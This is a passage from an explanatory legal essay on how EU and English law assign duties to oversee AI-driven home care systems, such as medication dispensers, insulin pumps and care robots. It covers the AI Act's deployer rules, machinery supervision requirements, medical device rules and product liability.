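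The Omnibus also postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. A company that has sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model under the old rules until it changes the design significantly. An insulin system launched in July 2028 might therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

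### The daughter is not a deployer

The Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, excludes anyone who uses AI in "a personal non-professional activity". So neither the daughter nor her mother has a duty under Article 26 to learn how the system works or to watch it.

This is sensible, because it would be unreasonable to fine a woman for failing to train herself to supervise her mother's dispenser. But Article 14 relies on deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers leave to them. A private home has no deployer to do this, so only the built-in measures remain.

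The care company is a professional user, but it may deny being the deployer. The definition covers whoever uses a system "under its authority". The daughter bought the system and holds the account, while the company's worker reads alerts and adjusts the schedule. A court could reasonably decide that adjusting the schedule makes the company a deployer. A company that only received alerts would have a better argument that it isn't one, and it might prefer to do less for its clients to preserve that argument.

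As a deployer of AI, the company must support its staff's AI literacy, meaning their understanding of the systems they work with, whether or not those systems are high-risk. The European Union softened this duty in 2026 and made explicit that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Robots that move

For machines that move around by themselves, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery is more specific than the AI Act. It applies from 20 January 2027. It defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising an autonomous mobile machine, and where relevant the machine must have a "supervisory function" with these features:

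- The supervisor receives information remotely, including alerts about dangers that require intervention.
- This information gives a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and position.
- The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- These commands work only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are operational.
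- If the function is not active, the machine cannot run.

The last requirement is unusually strong because the machine stops when the means of supervising it are missing. However, the European Union defines the supervisory function as "non permanent" surveillance, so the manufacturer has to provide the link, but nobody has to be monitoring the machine through it. The machine must therefore carry out its safety functions by itself. It must also either work inside a protected enclosure or detect people, pets and obstacles nearby, and in a home only detection is practical.

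Read literally, the rule about seeing the working area prevents a remote operator from stopping a robot in a bedroom if the resident has covered its camera. The robot's own sensors would have to protect her, or somebody in the room would have to reach the emergency stop.

An operator who steers a robot through a chore, as 1X's employees do with NEO, is controlling it remotely, which goes beyond what a supervisor is allowed to do. The European Union requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if the driver loses control or the control signal does not arrive in time.

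It is uncertain whether any of this covers a robot that a family buys. The machinery rules exclude household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover them. A robot vacuum is plainly such an appliance. The exclusion does not apply to motorized furniture. A humanoid that folds towels might or might not be excluded. A cleaning company's robot probably counts as machinery because the company uses it commercially.

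If a humanoid counts as a household appliance, the supervisory function doesn't apply to it, and Article 14 probably won't either. Under the Omnibus, a product's AI isn't high-risk merely because the product needs outside assessment for radio interference. General safety rules would still require the robot to be safe, but they contain no comparable provision on who can supervise it.

If a care robot counts as machinery, the AI Act's requirements will reach it indirectly, through the machinery rules. The European Union has told the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to those rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The new requirements must reflect several parts of the AI Act, including Article 14, which covers designing systems for human oversight, but not Article 26, which covers the duties of organisations that use them. A manufacturer would therefore have to make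 a care robot easy to oversee, but the care company using it would have no matching duty under the AI Act to appoint a competent overseer.

Manufacturers can also follow ISO 13482, a 2014 international safety standard for personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist a person and robots that carry people, but not medical devices. It treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard, along with more familiar hazards such as collisions and batteries. The draft revision extends the standard to service robots generally, which would suit machines that clean both homes and offices. The standard is voluntary and governs how companies build robots, but it does not cover whether families supervise them.

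### Insulin systems

Medical devices have stricter rules. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, closed-loop systems that measure a patient's condition and treat it belong to class III, the highest risk class. An independent body must examine them before sale. The manufacturer must then keep collecting evidence about their performance and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days.

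The regulation also covers users who have no training. Where appropriate, a device for lay people must let them check that it will work properly when they use it and warn them if it has failed to give a valid result. These requirements apply in private homes and give the wearer of an insulin pump some of the support that Article 14 gives a professional overseer.

The AI Act may add less to this than it appears to. A pump whose dose follows a fixed formula may not count as AI. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit the Act's requirements, including those on oversight, where device law already protects people equally well. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. This seems a fair way to avoid duplicate paperwork, provided the judgment of equal protection covers the parent who manages a small child's pump as well as the pump's reliability.

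### Paying for the harm

Product liability law deals with compensation, and it mostly avoids Matthias's problem because the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. She has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes four changes that matter for learning systems at home:

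- Software counts as a product, whether or not it comes inside a device.
- A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to go on learning after sale.
- A manufacturer can't escape liability because the defect appeared later, if it came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, within the manufacturer's control.
- If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one where the injured person shows that it is likely.

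The woman would have a good claim over the dispenser that put two doses seven hours apart. Her claim over the old tablet is weaker, because that dispenser did what it was set to do. She would have to argue that people are entitled to expect a dispenser to stop when a doctor changes the dose. Otherwise she would have to sue the care company for negligence under national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

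The new directive also offers some protection against the moral crumple zone. If a defect and somebody else's failure to act both contributed to the harm, the manufacturer still owes the injured person full compensation. It couldn't pay the woman less by arguing that her daughter should have checked the app. It could pay less if the woman herself was at fault, for example if she ignored a clear warning, though a court should hesitate to blame someone who bought a dispenser because she forgets things.

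Compensation gives manufacturers a reason to make safer machines. It doesn't put anybody in the room.

### The same flat in England

None of these EU rules would directly govern the flat if it were in England, where the AI Act has no equivalent. A company that provides personal care there must register with the Care Quality Commission. Registered providers must manage medicines properly and safely, and make sure that the equipment they use for care is safe and that staff use it safely. These duties fit the case of the old tablet better than Article 14 does, because they apply whether or not the dispenser is intelligent. The provider must run it safely, and leaving a changed dose until Wednesday looks like a failure to do so.

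A company that only monitors alerts and phones a relative may not have to register, because the rules define personal care mainly as hands-on help with things like washing, dressing and eating. A provider that replaces an evening visit with a dispenser and a screen may therefore be moving towards the least regulated part of the market.

In English law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to goods and electricity, so it is doubtful whether it covers software sold separately. A manufacturer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, which could defeat a claim about a defect that arose from what a dispenser learned in its second year. The Law Commission began reviewing the Act in 2025.

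Someone who takes on the care of a helpless relative can owe her a legal duty. In 1977 the Court of Appeal upheld the manslaughter convictions of a couple who had taken in the man's ill sister and failed to get help for her. A daughter who glances at an app is in a very different position. But if she had told the care company to cancel its visits because she would watch the alerts herself, a court might well consider whether she had taken on such a duty.

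### Who has to watch

The table shows which overseers have a legal duty to watch a system.

| Overseer | Duty |
|---|---|
| Owner, at home | None under the AI Act |
| Care recipient | None |
| Relative | None under the AI Act, though English law may impose one on someone who has taken on the care |
| Care worker | Through the employer, if it deploys a high-risk system in the EU or is a registered provider in England |
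| Remote operator | None in the machinery rules, which cover what the operator can see and do |

Most of the duties in these laws fall on manufacturers, who must make oversight possible, and on organisations that provide care. The homes where nobody has a legal duty to oversee the equipment are those where a family buys it themselves and no care provider is involved. This hardly matters for a robot vacuum, but it does matter for a woman of 82 whose daughter ordered her dispenser online and then moved abroad.

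Extending the deployer's duties to relatives would be a poor solution, because the law would then blame the daughter for failures she had little control over. A better rule would require any system sold for frail people living alone to be safe with nobody watching it. A manufacturer that couldn't meet this standard could sell the dispenser only with a monitoring service, which would be responsible for reading the doctor's message before eight o'clock.
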